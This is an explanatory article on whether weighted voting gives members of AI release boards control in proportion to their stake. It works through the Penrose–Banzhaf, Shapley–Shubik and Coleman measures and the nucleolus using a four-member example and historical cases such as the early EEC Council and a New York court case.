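# Does weighted voting give members control in proportion to their stake in AI governance bodies?

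## What is weighted voting, and what would control in proportion to stake mean?

In weighted voting, some members cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote this way at company meetings, as do member states at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. According to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by the research organisation Forethought, the main attraction of weighted voting is that powerful members are more willing to join a body that gives them more votes, though weaker members then run a greater risk that the others will exploit them.

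Some proposals for governing advanced AI would use weighted voting to decide whether to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Suppose a consortium must approve every release and gives each member votes in proportion to its investment. A member that invested 25% of the money casts 25% of the votes, but it may have more or less than 25% of the control. Under some rules, it has exactly as much control as a member that invested 10%.

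The question arises for two kinds of body. The first is an intergovernmental consortium. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one, an "Intelsat for AGI", in which countries would have votes weighted by equity on deployment and on the release of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, not voting weights). The second is the board of an AI company, which shareholders ordinarily elect with votes in proportion to their shares. The term *release board* covers any consortium, council or company board that must approve the release of a frontier model.

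### The terms

A member's *voting weight* is the number of votes it casts, or its share of all the votes. A proposal passes if the weights of the members who vote yes add up to at least a set total, called the *quota* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). Like almost all of the literature on voting power, this description simplifies by letting members vote only yes or no, with no separate option to abstain.

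A *winning coalition* is a set of members whose combined weight reaches the quota, and any other set is a losing coalition. "Coalition" here means only the members who vote yes, whether or not they have agreed on anything beforehand, whereas in ordinary politics it means an alliance.

A member is *decisive* when its switch from no to yes turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With a quota of 51, a member with 10 votes is decisive when the other members cast between 41 and 50 yes votes. Below 41, the proposal fails even with the member's support, and above 50, it passes without it. A member's influence on the result therefore depends on which totals the other members' votes can produce, not only on how many votes it has.

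A member of a weighted voting body can hold one of three extreme positions. A *dictator* can pass or block any proposal alone, as a member with 51 of 100 votes can when the quota is 51. A *veto member* can block any proposal because no coalition wins without it, but it may need help to pass one. A *powerless member*, usually called a dummy or a null player in the literature, has votes but is never decisive. If there is a dictator, all the other members are powerless, even if they together hold 49% of the votes.

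### A board of four members

For example, members A, B, C and D have made 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent of the total investment in a consortium, and each has one vote per percentage point. The four members can split between yes and no in sixteen ways. The table lists every coalition with the 51 votes needed for a simple majority and shows which of them also have the 67 needed for two-thirds.

| Members voting yes | Votes | Quota 51 | Quota 67 |
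|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100 | wins | wins |
| A, B, C | 90 | wins | wins |
| A, B, D | 80 | wins | wins |
| A, C, D | 75 | wins | wins |
| A, B | 70 | wins | wins |
| A, C | 65 | wins | loses |
| A, D | 55 | wins | loses |
| B, C, D | 55 | wins | loses |

The other eight patterns lose under both quotas. The heaviest of them, A alone and B with C, reach only 45.

When 51 votes are needed, a proposal passes if A and at least one other member support it, or if B, C and D all support it without A. This makes B, C and D interchangeable. If B and D swapped their 25 and 10 votes, each of the sixteen voting patterns would still give the same result. B is decisive when A is the only other member in favour, or when C and D are in favour and A is against. The same is true of D, with the roles of B and D swapped. B therefore has two and a half times D's stake but the same power over the outcome.

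Different sets of votes can produce the same winning coalitions. *The Nucleolus of Large Majority Games* (Kurz, Napel and Nohn, 2013), a paper on how voters might divide a prize, gives the example of four members with 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes and a quota of 8. The same coalitions win if the members have 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 3. They also win on the four-member board with stakes of 45, 25, 20 and 10 and a quota of 51. That board therefore has one large member and three small members with equal voting power, even though the three smaller stakes differ.

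Raising the quota to 67 changes the members' power even though their votes stay the same. A is now in every winning coalition, which makes it a veto member, but it is still not a dictator because it cannot pass anything alone. B is now more powerful than C or D, because A and B together have enough votes, while A and C fall two short. C and D remain interchangeable, although C has twice as many votes as D, because A needs either B or both C and D to win.

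### Luxembourg in the early EEC Council

The standard historical example comes from the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 until the enlargement of 1973, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The quota was 12 out of 17, which left Luxembourg powerless even though it had nearly 6% of the votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other five countries' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) points out that a winning coalition with no superfluous member consisted of either the three large countries or two large countries and both medium ones.

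This textbook account needs some qualification. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) finds that, under the treaty, the rule just described applied only when the Council was acting on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted decisions required 12 votes from at least four members. Luxembourg could then be decisive only if the three large countries voted in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands voted against, because the large countries had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth member. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise in 1966 gave each an informal veto where its vital interests were at risk. In practice, Luxembourg therefore had a good deal more power than its single vote suggests, but the treaty still gave a founding member a vote that could never matter under the rule for Commission proposals.

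In 1973 Luxembourg went from one vote to two, while the large countries went from four to ten, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, a table from an archive on European integration. The amended treaty, in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, set the quota for Commission proposals at 41 of the nine members' 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, yet it could now be decisive, because the four large countries together had 40 votes and Luxembourg's two were enough to reach the quota. Its position had improved further by 1981. Felsenthal and Machover observe that under that year's rule Luxembourg, with two votes, was interchangeable with Denmark and Ireland, which had three each.

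Power can, however, be nearly proportional to votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the worry about a gap between the two to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that if each state's representatives always voted together, the large states would have more power in the House of Representatives than their numbers of seats implied. He was right that votes and power are different things, as he wrote in 1788, but the House was a poor example. With thirteen blocs of between one and ten votes and a quota of 33 out of 65, each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes by the measure that Felsenthal and Machover prefer.

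### What counts as stake

"Stake" has at least two meanings. It can mean the money a member has invested, or how much the member stands to gain or lose from the body's decisions. A member can have a large stake in one sense and a small stake in the other.

Existing organisations measure stake in different ways. According to Forethought's overview, votes at the World Bank depend mainly on shares of capital, and votes at ITER, the international fusion project, depend on contributions. At Intelsat, the satellite organisation after which the AGI proposal is named, votes depended on how much each member used the system. Usage seems closer to exposure than to investment, since a heavy user suffers most if the service is badly run. Financial stake is also ambiguous. Forethought quotes a criticism of the World Bank that ownership shares tracked contributions well when the bank began, but some large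 shareholders now have influence out of proportion to what they currently pay.

On a release board, a member's stake could differ sharply between the two senses. Suppose that D, which invested 10, has an economy that a misused model could badly damage, while A, which invested 45, is well protected. Votes in proportion to investment give D a tenth of the total however much it has to lose. No single set of weights can be proportional to both kinds of stake unless members' investments happen to be proportional to what they could lose. From here on, a member's stake in the four-member board means its investment.

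### What counts as control

Control also has more than one meaning. One is influence over a yes-or-no vote, or how far a member's own vote can settle whether a proposal passes. Felsenthal and Machover call this I-power. They assume that members vote on the merits as they see them, and that the result affects every member, however they voted.

A narrower sense of control is the ability to block proposals. The sociologist James Coleman, in 1971 work that Felsenthal and Machover discuss, separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it. At a quota of 51, the distinction doesn't matter for the four-member board, because any coalition that can block a proposal can also pass one. At 67, it matters a lot. A can block alone, and B can block with either C or D, though neither pair comes close to passing a proposal. At 100, D can block a release with its 10 votes, just as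 A can. A member that mainly fears a premature release will value the power to prevent action, while one that wants a return on its investment will care more about the power to initiate it, which a high quota reduces.

Control can also mean the share a member gets of whatever the decision yields. Felsenthal and Machover call this P-power, with P for "purse". The members of a winning coalition divide a fixed prize among themselves, and a member's power is the part it can expect to get. This makes sense only if the winners can divide the prize and can strike binding bargains before the vote. Felsenthal and Machover add that a secret ballot rules it out, since nobody could check who had kept to the bargain. Coleman thought such cases unusual. Most bodies decide whether to take some action, and the winners cannot share out its consequences as they like.

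A release decision plausibly has elements of both. The risks of a released model fall on all the members, and on outsiders, regardless of how anyone voted, so influence and blocking are the relevant notions for those risks. But members might also bargain for early access or development contracts in exchange for a yes vote, and the expected share matters for that bargaining. If the founding agreement already divides revenue by equity, each member's part is proportional to its investment whatever the voting rule, and the vote determines only whether there will be any revenue.

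All three notions concern what the voting rule alone lets a member do. Actual influence also depends on diplomacy, alliances and how strongly members feel about an issue. The four largest members of the European Union had ten votes each in 1995, but nobody supposed that this made them equally influential. An alliance can even give influence to a member that is powerless under the rule. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* shows that if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had agreed to cast their five votes together, following whatever any two of them preferred, Luxembourg could have swung the bloc's vote and, through it, the Council's. Still, the formal rule is the part that the designers of a release board can write into its charter.

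Whether B has 25% of the control depends on which of these meanings of control is used. B has the same influence as D at a quota of 51 and more than D at 67. It cannot block anything alone at either quota. If control means a share of a prize, B should be able to ask for more at 67, where A needs either B or both C and D, than at 51, where A needs only one partner and B competes with C and D to be it. The phrase "25% of the control" is also hard to interpret. A quarter of a prize is a definite amount because the shares add up to the whole, but a member either has a veto or lacks one. Felsenthal and Machover warn that influence does not add up like money, because members that agree to vote as a bloc in effect create a different voting rule, under which the bloc's influence need not equal the sum of what they had separately. We therefore need a way to measure influence before we can compare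 B's influence with its 25% of the investment.

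## How is a member's power over a yes-or-no decision measured?

Researchers mostly measure voting power in one of two ways. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the share of the other members' yes/no patterns in which a member's vote decides the outcome. For the Shapley–Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time, and a member's score is the share of possible orders in which it brings the coalition to the quota. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) write in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that the Penrose–Banzhaf index assumes all coalitions are equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index assumes all orders of joining are equally likely.

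### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed his measure in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He reasoned that a powerful member gets its way more often than a weak one. But a member can also get its way by luck. Even Luxembourg, which was powerless under the main EEC rule of 1958, would have been on the successful side in half of all possible votes. Penrose therefore counted only the success beyond one half. In the version that he published in 1952,

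power = 2 × (share of voting patterns in which the member gets its way) − 1.

A member's score ranges from 0 for a powerless member to 1 for a dictator. Felsenthal and Machover calculate these scores for the six EEC countries, whose votes could split between yes and no in 64 ways. France would get its way in 42 of the 64 and Belgium in 38. Doubling each fraction and subtracting 1 gives France a score of 5/16 and Belgium 3/16.

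Penrose also noticed that this score equals the probability that the member is decisive if all the others vote by tossing fair coins. That makes it easier to calculate. In a body of n members, the others can vote in 2^(n−1) different patterns. If member i is decisive in d(i) of them, then

Penrose–Banzhaf index of i = d(i) / 2^(n−1).

For each member of the four-member board, the other three can vote in 2³ = 8 patterns. The table lists the patterns in which each member is decisive, identifying each pattern by the other members who vote yes.

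| Member | Decisive at quota 51 when these others vote yes | Decisive at quota 67 when these others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B; C; D; B and C; B and D; C and D | B; B and C; B and D; C and D; B, C and D |
| B | A; C and D | A; A and C; A and D |
| C | A; B and D | A and D |
| D | A; B and C | A and C |

At a quota of 51, A is decisive in all but two of the eight patterns. If nobody else is in favour, A's 45 votes are too few, and if B, C and D are all in favour, their 55 votes are enough without A. A's index is therefore 6/8, while B, C and D each have 2/8. At a quota of 67, A can no longer pass a proposal with only C or only D, but B, C and D can no longer pass one without A. A's index falls to 5/8, B's rises to 3/8, and C's and D's each fall to 1/8.

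Felsenthal and Machover show that the index can also be read as a price. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' views. The outsider should be willing to pay up to £1 million times a member's index to control that member's vote. At a quota of 51, B's and D's votes are each worth £250,000. At 67, B's is worth £375,000 and D's £125,000.

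John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same count in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. He was interested only in how one voter's power compares with another's. The normalised index therefore divides each member's count by the total for all members:

normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index of i = d(i) / (sum of the counts d for all members).

The counts at 51 are 6, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 12, so A has 1/2 of the power and the others have 1/6 each. At 67, the counts are 5, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so the shares are 1/2, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10.

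Normalised figures are easy to compare with shares of investment, but they can mislead when the voting rule changes. If the board required unanimity, each member would be decisive in only one pattern, the one in which everyone else votes yes. D's normalised share would rise from 1/6 at a quota of 51 to 1/4, even though its chance of being decisive would halve from 2/8 to 1/8. Felsenthal and Machover give the real example of Ireland, whose normalised index in the Council of Ministers rose when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Its chance of being decisive fell, but by less than that of most other members.

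### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, applying Shapley's earlier work on how players might divide the gains from cooperation. The member that brings the coalition to the quota is called *pivotal*.

Suppose that member i is decisive when a certain set of s other members is in favour. Those s members can come before i in s! different orders (s! means s × (s−1) × … × 1), and the remaining n−s−1 members can come after it in (n−s−1)! orders. Hence

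Shapley–Shubik index of i = sum of s! (n−s−1)! / n!, over all the sets of other members with which i is decisive.

Four members can line up in 4! = 24 orders. A set of one or two other members accounts for two of these orders, and the set of all three accounts for six. All the sets in the column for quota 51 contain one or two members, so the Shapley–Shubik index doubles every count, giving 12, 4, 4 and 4 out of 24, or 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Doubling every count leaves the shares unchanged, so the result exactly matches the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. *The average representation* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2018) reports the same values for members with 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 3, which is the same board with simpler numbers.

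At 67, A is also decisive when all three others are in favour, and that set counts for six orders instead of two. A is therefore pivotal in 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 14 orders, B in six, and C and D in two each.

| Member | Share of investment and votes | Both indices, quota 51 | Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf, quota 67 | Shapley–Shubik, quota 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% | 50% | 58.3% (7/12) |
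| B | 25% | 16.7% | 30% | 25% (3/12) |
| C | 20% | 16.7% | 10% | 8.3% (1/12) |
| D | 10% | 16.7% | 10% | 8.3% (1/12) |

B's share of the power therefore depends on the measure as well as the quota. At a quota of 67, B has a quarter of the investment and exactly a quarter of the power by Shapley–Shubik, but somewhat more by Penrose–Banzhaf. By either measure, C has half or less of the power that would be proportional to its investment.

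The two indices differ far more in some larger bodies. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) considers a body in which one member has 20% of the votes, many small members share the rest equally, and half the votes are enough to pass a proposal. With 100 small members, the large member has about 25% of the power by Shapley–Shubik and 74% by the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. With 300 small members, the Shapley–Shubik figure is still about 25%, but the Penrose–Banzhaf figure is nearly 100%.

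The gap comes from the different probability assumptions. When 100 small members vote by coin toss, their yes and no votes largely balance, so their yes votes nearly always come to between 30% and 50% of the total. In that range, the large member's 20% decides the outcome. In a random order, the large member is equally likely to arrive at any point. It is pivotal only if it arrives after about three-eighths of the small members have joined and before five-eighths have, which happens a quarter of the time.

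Petróczy uses only the Penrose–Banzhaf index to measure voting power in the International Monetary Fund. She cites the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence in bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. Company ownership is often divided this way too, so the choice of index could matter a good deal for a release board that shareholders elect.

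### Blocking a release and getting one approved

Neither index separates the power to stop a proposal from the power to pass one. Coleman's two measures from 1971 do. Every pattern in which a member is decisive pairs a winning coalition that includes the member with a losing coalition that lacks only that member. Coleman's measures therefore use the same count d(i) as the Penrose–Banzhaf index but divide it by different totals:

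power to prevent action = d(i) / (number of winning coalitions)

power to initiate action = d(i) / (number of losing coalitions).

A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member withdrew its support. A member's power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member added its support.

With a quota of 51, eight of the sixteen coalitions win and eight lose. Each member's two powers are therefore equal, at 6/8 for A and 2/8 for each of the others. With a quota of 67, five coalitions win and eleven lose.

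| Member | Prevent, quota 67 | Initiate, quota 67 | Prevent, quota 100 | Initiate, quota 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/5 | 5/11 | 1/1 | 1/15 |
| B | 3/5 | 3/11 | 1/1 | 1/15 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/11 | 1/1 | 1/15 |
| D | 1/5 | 1/11 | 1/1 | 1/15 |

With a quota of 67, A can block any proposal but can turn only five of the eleven losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them. Of the other six, three already include A (A alone, A with C, and A with D), and three would still lose with A's 45 votes (C alone, D alone, and the case where nobody is in favour). A's Penrose–Banzhaf index of 5/8 is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of its power to block (1) and its power to get a proposal passed (5/11), so the index alone doesn't show how much the two differ.

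On a release board, the effect of A's power to prevent action depends on which act needs the votes. If a model stays unreleased until 67 votes approve it, A can keep any model off the market. But if the charter treats withdrawing a model already in use as a new proposal, which also needs 67 votes, A can keep that model on the market even if B, C and D, with 55% of the investment, all want to withdraw it. A high quota is cautious only if models stay unreleased by default. A board that wanted caution in both cases would need a lower quota for withdrawal than for approval.

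### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices measure different things, though for a long time most writers treated them as rival measures of the same thing. The Penrose–Banzhaf index and Coleman's variants measure a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, and Shapley wrote that in a voting game "the acquisition of power is the payoff."

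A committee of four members with one vote each shows the difference. Each member is decisive in three of the eight ways the other three can vote if a proposal needs three votes to pass, but in only one if it needs all four. The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/4 in both cases. That makes sense for dividing a prize, since four members in identical positions can expect equal shares under either rule. But the index doesn't reflect that each member's chance of changing the result is two-thirds lower when all four votes are needed.

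The Shapley–Shubik index can be challenged even as a forecast of how members would divide a prize. Felsenthal and Machover point out that no compelling and realistic theory of bargaining exists for more than two players. Shapley instead listed conditions that a reasonable theory should meet and proved that only one set of expected payoffs meets them all. Someone who rejects a condition need not accept the payoffs. In 1954, Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover reject this claim because the proof covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to the narrower class of yes-or-no voting rules. Game theorists also have other ways to divide a prize, including the nucleolus, which starts from the complaints that coalitions could make about a proposed division.

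To measure a member's power on a release board, the Penrose–Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures are therefore suited to decisions about the risks of a release, and the Shapley–Shubik index is suited to any bargaining over early access or contracts.

### The objection that votes are not random

The main objection to the Penrose–Banzhaf index is that it treats each member's vote as an independent coin toss. Members of a release board would read the same safety evaluations and worry about the same competitors, so they would probably tend to vote the same way.

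This can change the results a lot. Suppose that all four members have the same probability of voting yes on a proposal, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A's chance of being decisive at a quota of 51 is then 1/2 instead of 3/4. This equals A's Shapley–Shubik index, and the two also match under other voting rules. Felsenthal and Machover credit Philip Straffin with deriving the index this way, as a measure of influence, in 1977, but they object that it makes the voters behave like identical clones. With even stronger agreement, where B, C and D always voted alike, A would never be decisive at 51 and so would have no influence.

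Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption on election results. They questioned its use in two-stage systems, where citizens elect a representative who then casts a weighted vote in a larger body. If citizens tossed coins, large electorates would split almost evenly, and the winning margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. Penrose had inferred that a country's votes in a world assembly should grow only with the square root of its population, so a nation of 400 million would have ten times the votes of a nation of 4 million, rather than a hundred times.

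In real elections, margins shrink more slowly as the number of voters grows than they would if voters tossed coins. Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power, which should be −0.5 under coin tossing. For the state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections. To find out why, they took the presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing and reassigned the districts to states at random. The best fit became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected from coin tossing. The coin-tossing assumption had failed because voters in the same state, region or country tend to shift together. Gelman and colleagues conclude that giving votes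 in proportion to population is roughly fair.

This is strong evidence against the square-root rule, but it comes from electorates much larger than a board of four. Gelman and colleagues accept that power can be out of proportion to votes in a small body, and give the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under majority rule, where the smallest has no power and the other three have equal power. The square-root rule fails in large electorates because voters shift together, and members of a release board could do the same.

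### The American court cases

The US Supreme Court has raised a similar objection. In the early 1960s, it ruled that each person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same as anyone else's. Banzhaf criticised the idea that weighted voting could satisfy those rulings in a 1965 article. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), the Court called his method theoretical and unrealistic because it left out party, race, past voting and other political factors.

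The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The board managed much of the city's business, including contracts and land use. Three officials elected by the whole city had two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one vote each, although Brooklyn had 2.2 million people and Staten Island only 350,000. Voters from Brooklyn sued. The city defended the arrangement with the Banzhaf index. There were 552 combinations of votes in which some member could determine the result. Each citywide official accounted for 104 of them (18.8%) and each borough president for 48 (8.7%). The city then divided each official's power by the square root of the population they represented, and found that voting power across the boroughs differed by at most 30.8% of the ideal. The Court preferred a method based on population, which put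 the difference at 78%.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the arrangement. It agreed with the lower court that the index ignored partisanship, race and voting habits and did not reflect how the board actually worked. It also held that equal representation does not require an inquiry into each district's real power over legislation, which would be a "difficult and ever-changing task." The city would probably have lost even if the Court had accepted the index. Justice Blackmun wrote separately that even a deviation of 30.8% was too large.

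The weakest part of the city's calculation was arguably its use of square roots, which was largely why the deviation came out low. The square roots depend on an assumption about large electorates that Gelman and colleagues later tested and rejected. The measure of power on the board was less of a problem, because the citywide officials had 18.2% of the votes each and the borough presidents 9.1%, so votes and power nearly matched.

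Felsenthal and Machover read the two cases as a rejection of weighted voting itself. The *Morris* opinion seems narrower. The Court refused to use the index as its test of equality, and it expressly left open whether other structures for the board would be constitutional. The constitutional rule also concerns citizens who elect a government, so it does not settle how companies' shareholders or the members of an international consortium should vote.

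### Judging a rule before preferences are known

Defenders reply that the indices measure what Felsenthal and Machover call *a priori* voting power, the power a member has from the rule alone, and are not meant to predict votes. A charter's drafters have to choose a rule before they know what the members will vote on, or even who all the members will be. Penrose similarly argued in 1952 that voting is more random than it looks to the voter, because a representative's future decisions are hard to predict.

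Guesses about who will vote with whom can be wrong. Luther Martin feared for the small states on the assumption that each state would vote as a bloc, but Felsenthal and Machover cite the political scientist William Riker's conclusion that party, region and economic interest divided Congress much more than state lines did. A rule that Martin had designed around voting by state would have guarded against state blocs when other divisions mattered more.

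Gelman and colleagues agree that a voting system should not depend on passing political patterns. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is far from the national median. But they deny that this justifies modeling votes as coin tosses. Leech had argued that every combination of votes should count equally because each member has the right to vote as it chooses. Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because it can let votes be correlated. If votes are correlated in every system anyone has examined, a designer can know this in advance without knowing anyone's preferences.

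This answer seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the indices. A's veto at a quota of 67 and the equal positions of B, C and D at a quota of 51 do not depend on probabilities, but the exact index values do. A's 3/4 at a quota of 51, for example, is calculated under one neutral assumption and could be far from A's actual chance of deciding a release.

Once a board has a voting record, an analyst can replace the assumption of coin-flip voting with estimates of how likely each member is to vote yes. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) extends the Banzhaf index to members that are more likely to vote one way than the other. Under this measure, a member that is certain to vote yes on everything has no power, because the others have no reason to seek its vote. The measure could help a member of a release board estimate its present influence, but it is less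 useful for writing the charter, because the estimates would have to change whenever a government or a company's management changed.

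## What does the nucleolus add, and how is it found for a voting board?

The Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both count the cases in which a member is decisive. Finding the nucleolus instead involves taking a proposed division of a prize and looking for the coalitions with the strongest reason to reject it. *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced the idea for cooperative games in general, where each coalition can obtain some amount on its own. Voting is a special case in which a winning coalition can claim a prize of 1 and a losing coalition can claim nothing.

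An *imputation* is a division of the whole prize that gives each member at least what it could get alone. No member of the four-member board can pass a proposal alone, so an imputation is any four shares that add up to 1, with none below zero. The *excess* of a coalition measures its complaint about such a division:

excess of a coalition = what it could obtain on its own − the total share of its members.

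Suppose that the board divides the prize in proportion to investment and the quota is 51. A and D receive 0.55 between them but could claim 1, so their excess is 0.45. B, C and D also receive 0.55 and have the same excess. A and C have an excess of 0.35, and A and B of 0.30. A losing coalition never has a positive excess, because it could obtain nothing on its own. (Some writers reverse the sign, so that a negative number marks a complaint.)

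We compare two divisions by listing the excesses of all the coalitions under each, from largest to smallest. The better division is the one whose largest excess is smaller. If the largest excesses are equal, we compare the second largest, and so on. The *nucleolus* is the division that beats all others, and Schmeidler proved that there is always exactly one. Oishi (2019), in *A Generalization of Peleg's Representation Theorem on Constant-Sum Weighted Majority Games*, likens it to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare, except that here the worst-off are coalitions.

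### The board at a quota of 51

B, C and D are interchangeable at this quota, so the nucleolus must give them equal shares. If their shares differed, swapping two unequal shares would produce a second division with the same list of excesses, but the nucleolus is unique. Each of them therefore gets some share y, and A gets the remaining 1 − 3y.

A and any one other member receive (1 − 3y) + y = 1 − 2y between them, and B, C and D together receive 3y. Every other winning coalition contains one of these and receives at least as much, so its complaint is no worse. Raising y helps B, C and D but hurts the coalitions that include A, so the worst complaint is smallest where the two amounts are equal:

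1 − 2y = 3y, so y = 1/5.

The nucleolus is therefore 2/5 for A and 1/5 each for B, C and D. Kurz and colleagues report the same shares for their equivalent example with 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes. With this division, the largest excess is 2/5, compared with 0.45 when the division follows investment. It would be 1/2 if the members received their Shapley–Shubik shares, because B, C and D would together get only half the prize.

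A's share of 40% is a little below its 45% of the investment and well below the 50% that both indices give it. D's 20% is twice its share of the investment.

### Veto members

The result at a quota of 67 is much more extreme, with the nucleolus giving A the whole prize. A division is in the *core* if no coalition has a positive excess, which in a voting game means that every winning coalition must receive the whole prize. A and B can win at 67, so they must have all of it between them, which leaves nothing for C and D. A, C and D can also win, which leaves nothing for B. The only division in the core therefore gives everything to A. This division is also the nucleolus, because a division with no positive excess beats any division that has one.

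*On the computational complexity of weighted voting games* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) proves the general rule that only veto members can receive a positive share in a core division. If a member without a veto has a positive share, some coalition can win without it, and that coalition receives less than 1. The core is therefore empty when there are no veto members. At a quota of 51, for example, every division gives some winning coalition less than 1.

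If there are several veto members, any division of the prize among them is in the core. The nucleolus splits it equally. Every winning coalition has an excess of zero under any such division, so only the losing coalitions distinguish one division from another. A veto member with a share p, taken alone, has an excess of −p, so the veto member with the smallest share has the largest excess. Equal shares minimize this largest excess, so k veto members receive 1/k each.

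With this rule, we can find the nucleolus of the four-member board for every whole-number quota from 51 to 100.

| Quota | Veto members | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | none | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 56–75 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 76–80 | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 81–90 | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 91–100 | A, B, C, D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Raising the quota from 55 to 56 increases A's share of the prize from two-fifths to all of it, because B, C and D can no longer win without A. Further increases reduce A's share as other members gain vetoes. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, proves that a member's nucleolus share cannot lie strictly between 1/2 and 1 under any yes-or-no voting rule. He concludes that the nucleolus is the wrong measure when it is essential to distinguish degrees of influence for a large member. One of his examples is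 a community association whose four owners hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 percent and decide by two-thirds. It has the same winning coalitions as the board with a quota of 67.

At 67, B, C and D are all sometimes decisive, yet the nucleolus assigns them nothing. Felsenthal and Machover require a measure of power to be zero only for powerless members, so the nucleolus fails their test. Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, concedes that this is a solid reason why the nucleolus has been neglected as a measure of power. She replies that the zeros make sense as the result of competition. If B asks for 5% of the prize to join A, C and D can offer to join for 4% between them. B can then offer 3%, and the bidding continues until their shares reach zero.

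This assumes that B competes against C and D. If the three agreed to hold out together, A could not pass anything either, and they could reasonably ask for a substantial share. Modified versions of the nucleolus take account of what a coalition can block as well as what it can win. *The Modified Nucleolus as Canonical Representation of Weighted Majority Games* (1996) presents one. For the board at 67, it gives shares proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 1, the smallest whole-number votes that would produce the same winning coalitions. A would receive about 43%, B 29%, and C and D 14% each. How far A can exploit its veto therefore depends heavily on whether the other members can hold out together, which the voting rule does not determine.

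### Peleg's theorem

The nucleolus at a quota of 51 could also serve as the board's votes, because it is proportional to the 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes that produce the same winning coalitions. The game theorist Bezalel Peleg proved in 1968 that the nucleolus can serve as votes whenever a voting rule meets two conditions.

Peleg's theorem gives the nucleolus of a voting rule that meets two conditions. The rule must be *constant-sum*, meaning that whenever the members split into two camps, exactly one camp wins. It must also have *homogeneous weights*, meaning that the members' votes can be rewritten, without changing which coalitions win, so that every winning coalition that needs all its members has the same total. The nucleolus then equals those weights, scaled to add up to 1, with zero for any powerless member.

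Part of the proof is short. Under a constant-sum rule, the members outside a losing coalition always form a winning one. So if a division gives every winning coalition more than half the prize, it gives every losing coalition less than half, and the shares could replace the votes without changing which coalitions win. Dividing the prize in proportion to votes gives every winning coalition more than half. The nucleolus makes the smallest share of any winning coalition as large as possible, so it must do the same. As Oishi explains, the nucleolus is therefore a valid set of votes for any constant-sum weighted rule. It also follows that every member with any power receives something under a constant-sum rule. Homogeneity is needed only to determine which of the many valid sets of votes the nucleolus is.

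The theorem does not make power proportional to the votes in the charter, because those votes may not be homogeneous. On the four-member board they aren't, since the smallest winning coalitions at a quota of 51 have 70, 65, 55 and 55 votes. When the members' votes are rewritten as 2, 1, 1 and 1, each of these coalitions has 3. If the members had invested 40, 20, 20 and 20, their shares of the investment, the rewritten votes and the nucleolus would all match.

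Both conditions matter. At a quota of 67, the weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 are homogeneous because A and B together total 5, as do A, C and D. But when A and C face B and D, neither side can win, so the rule is not constant-sum, and the nucleolus is far from those weights.

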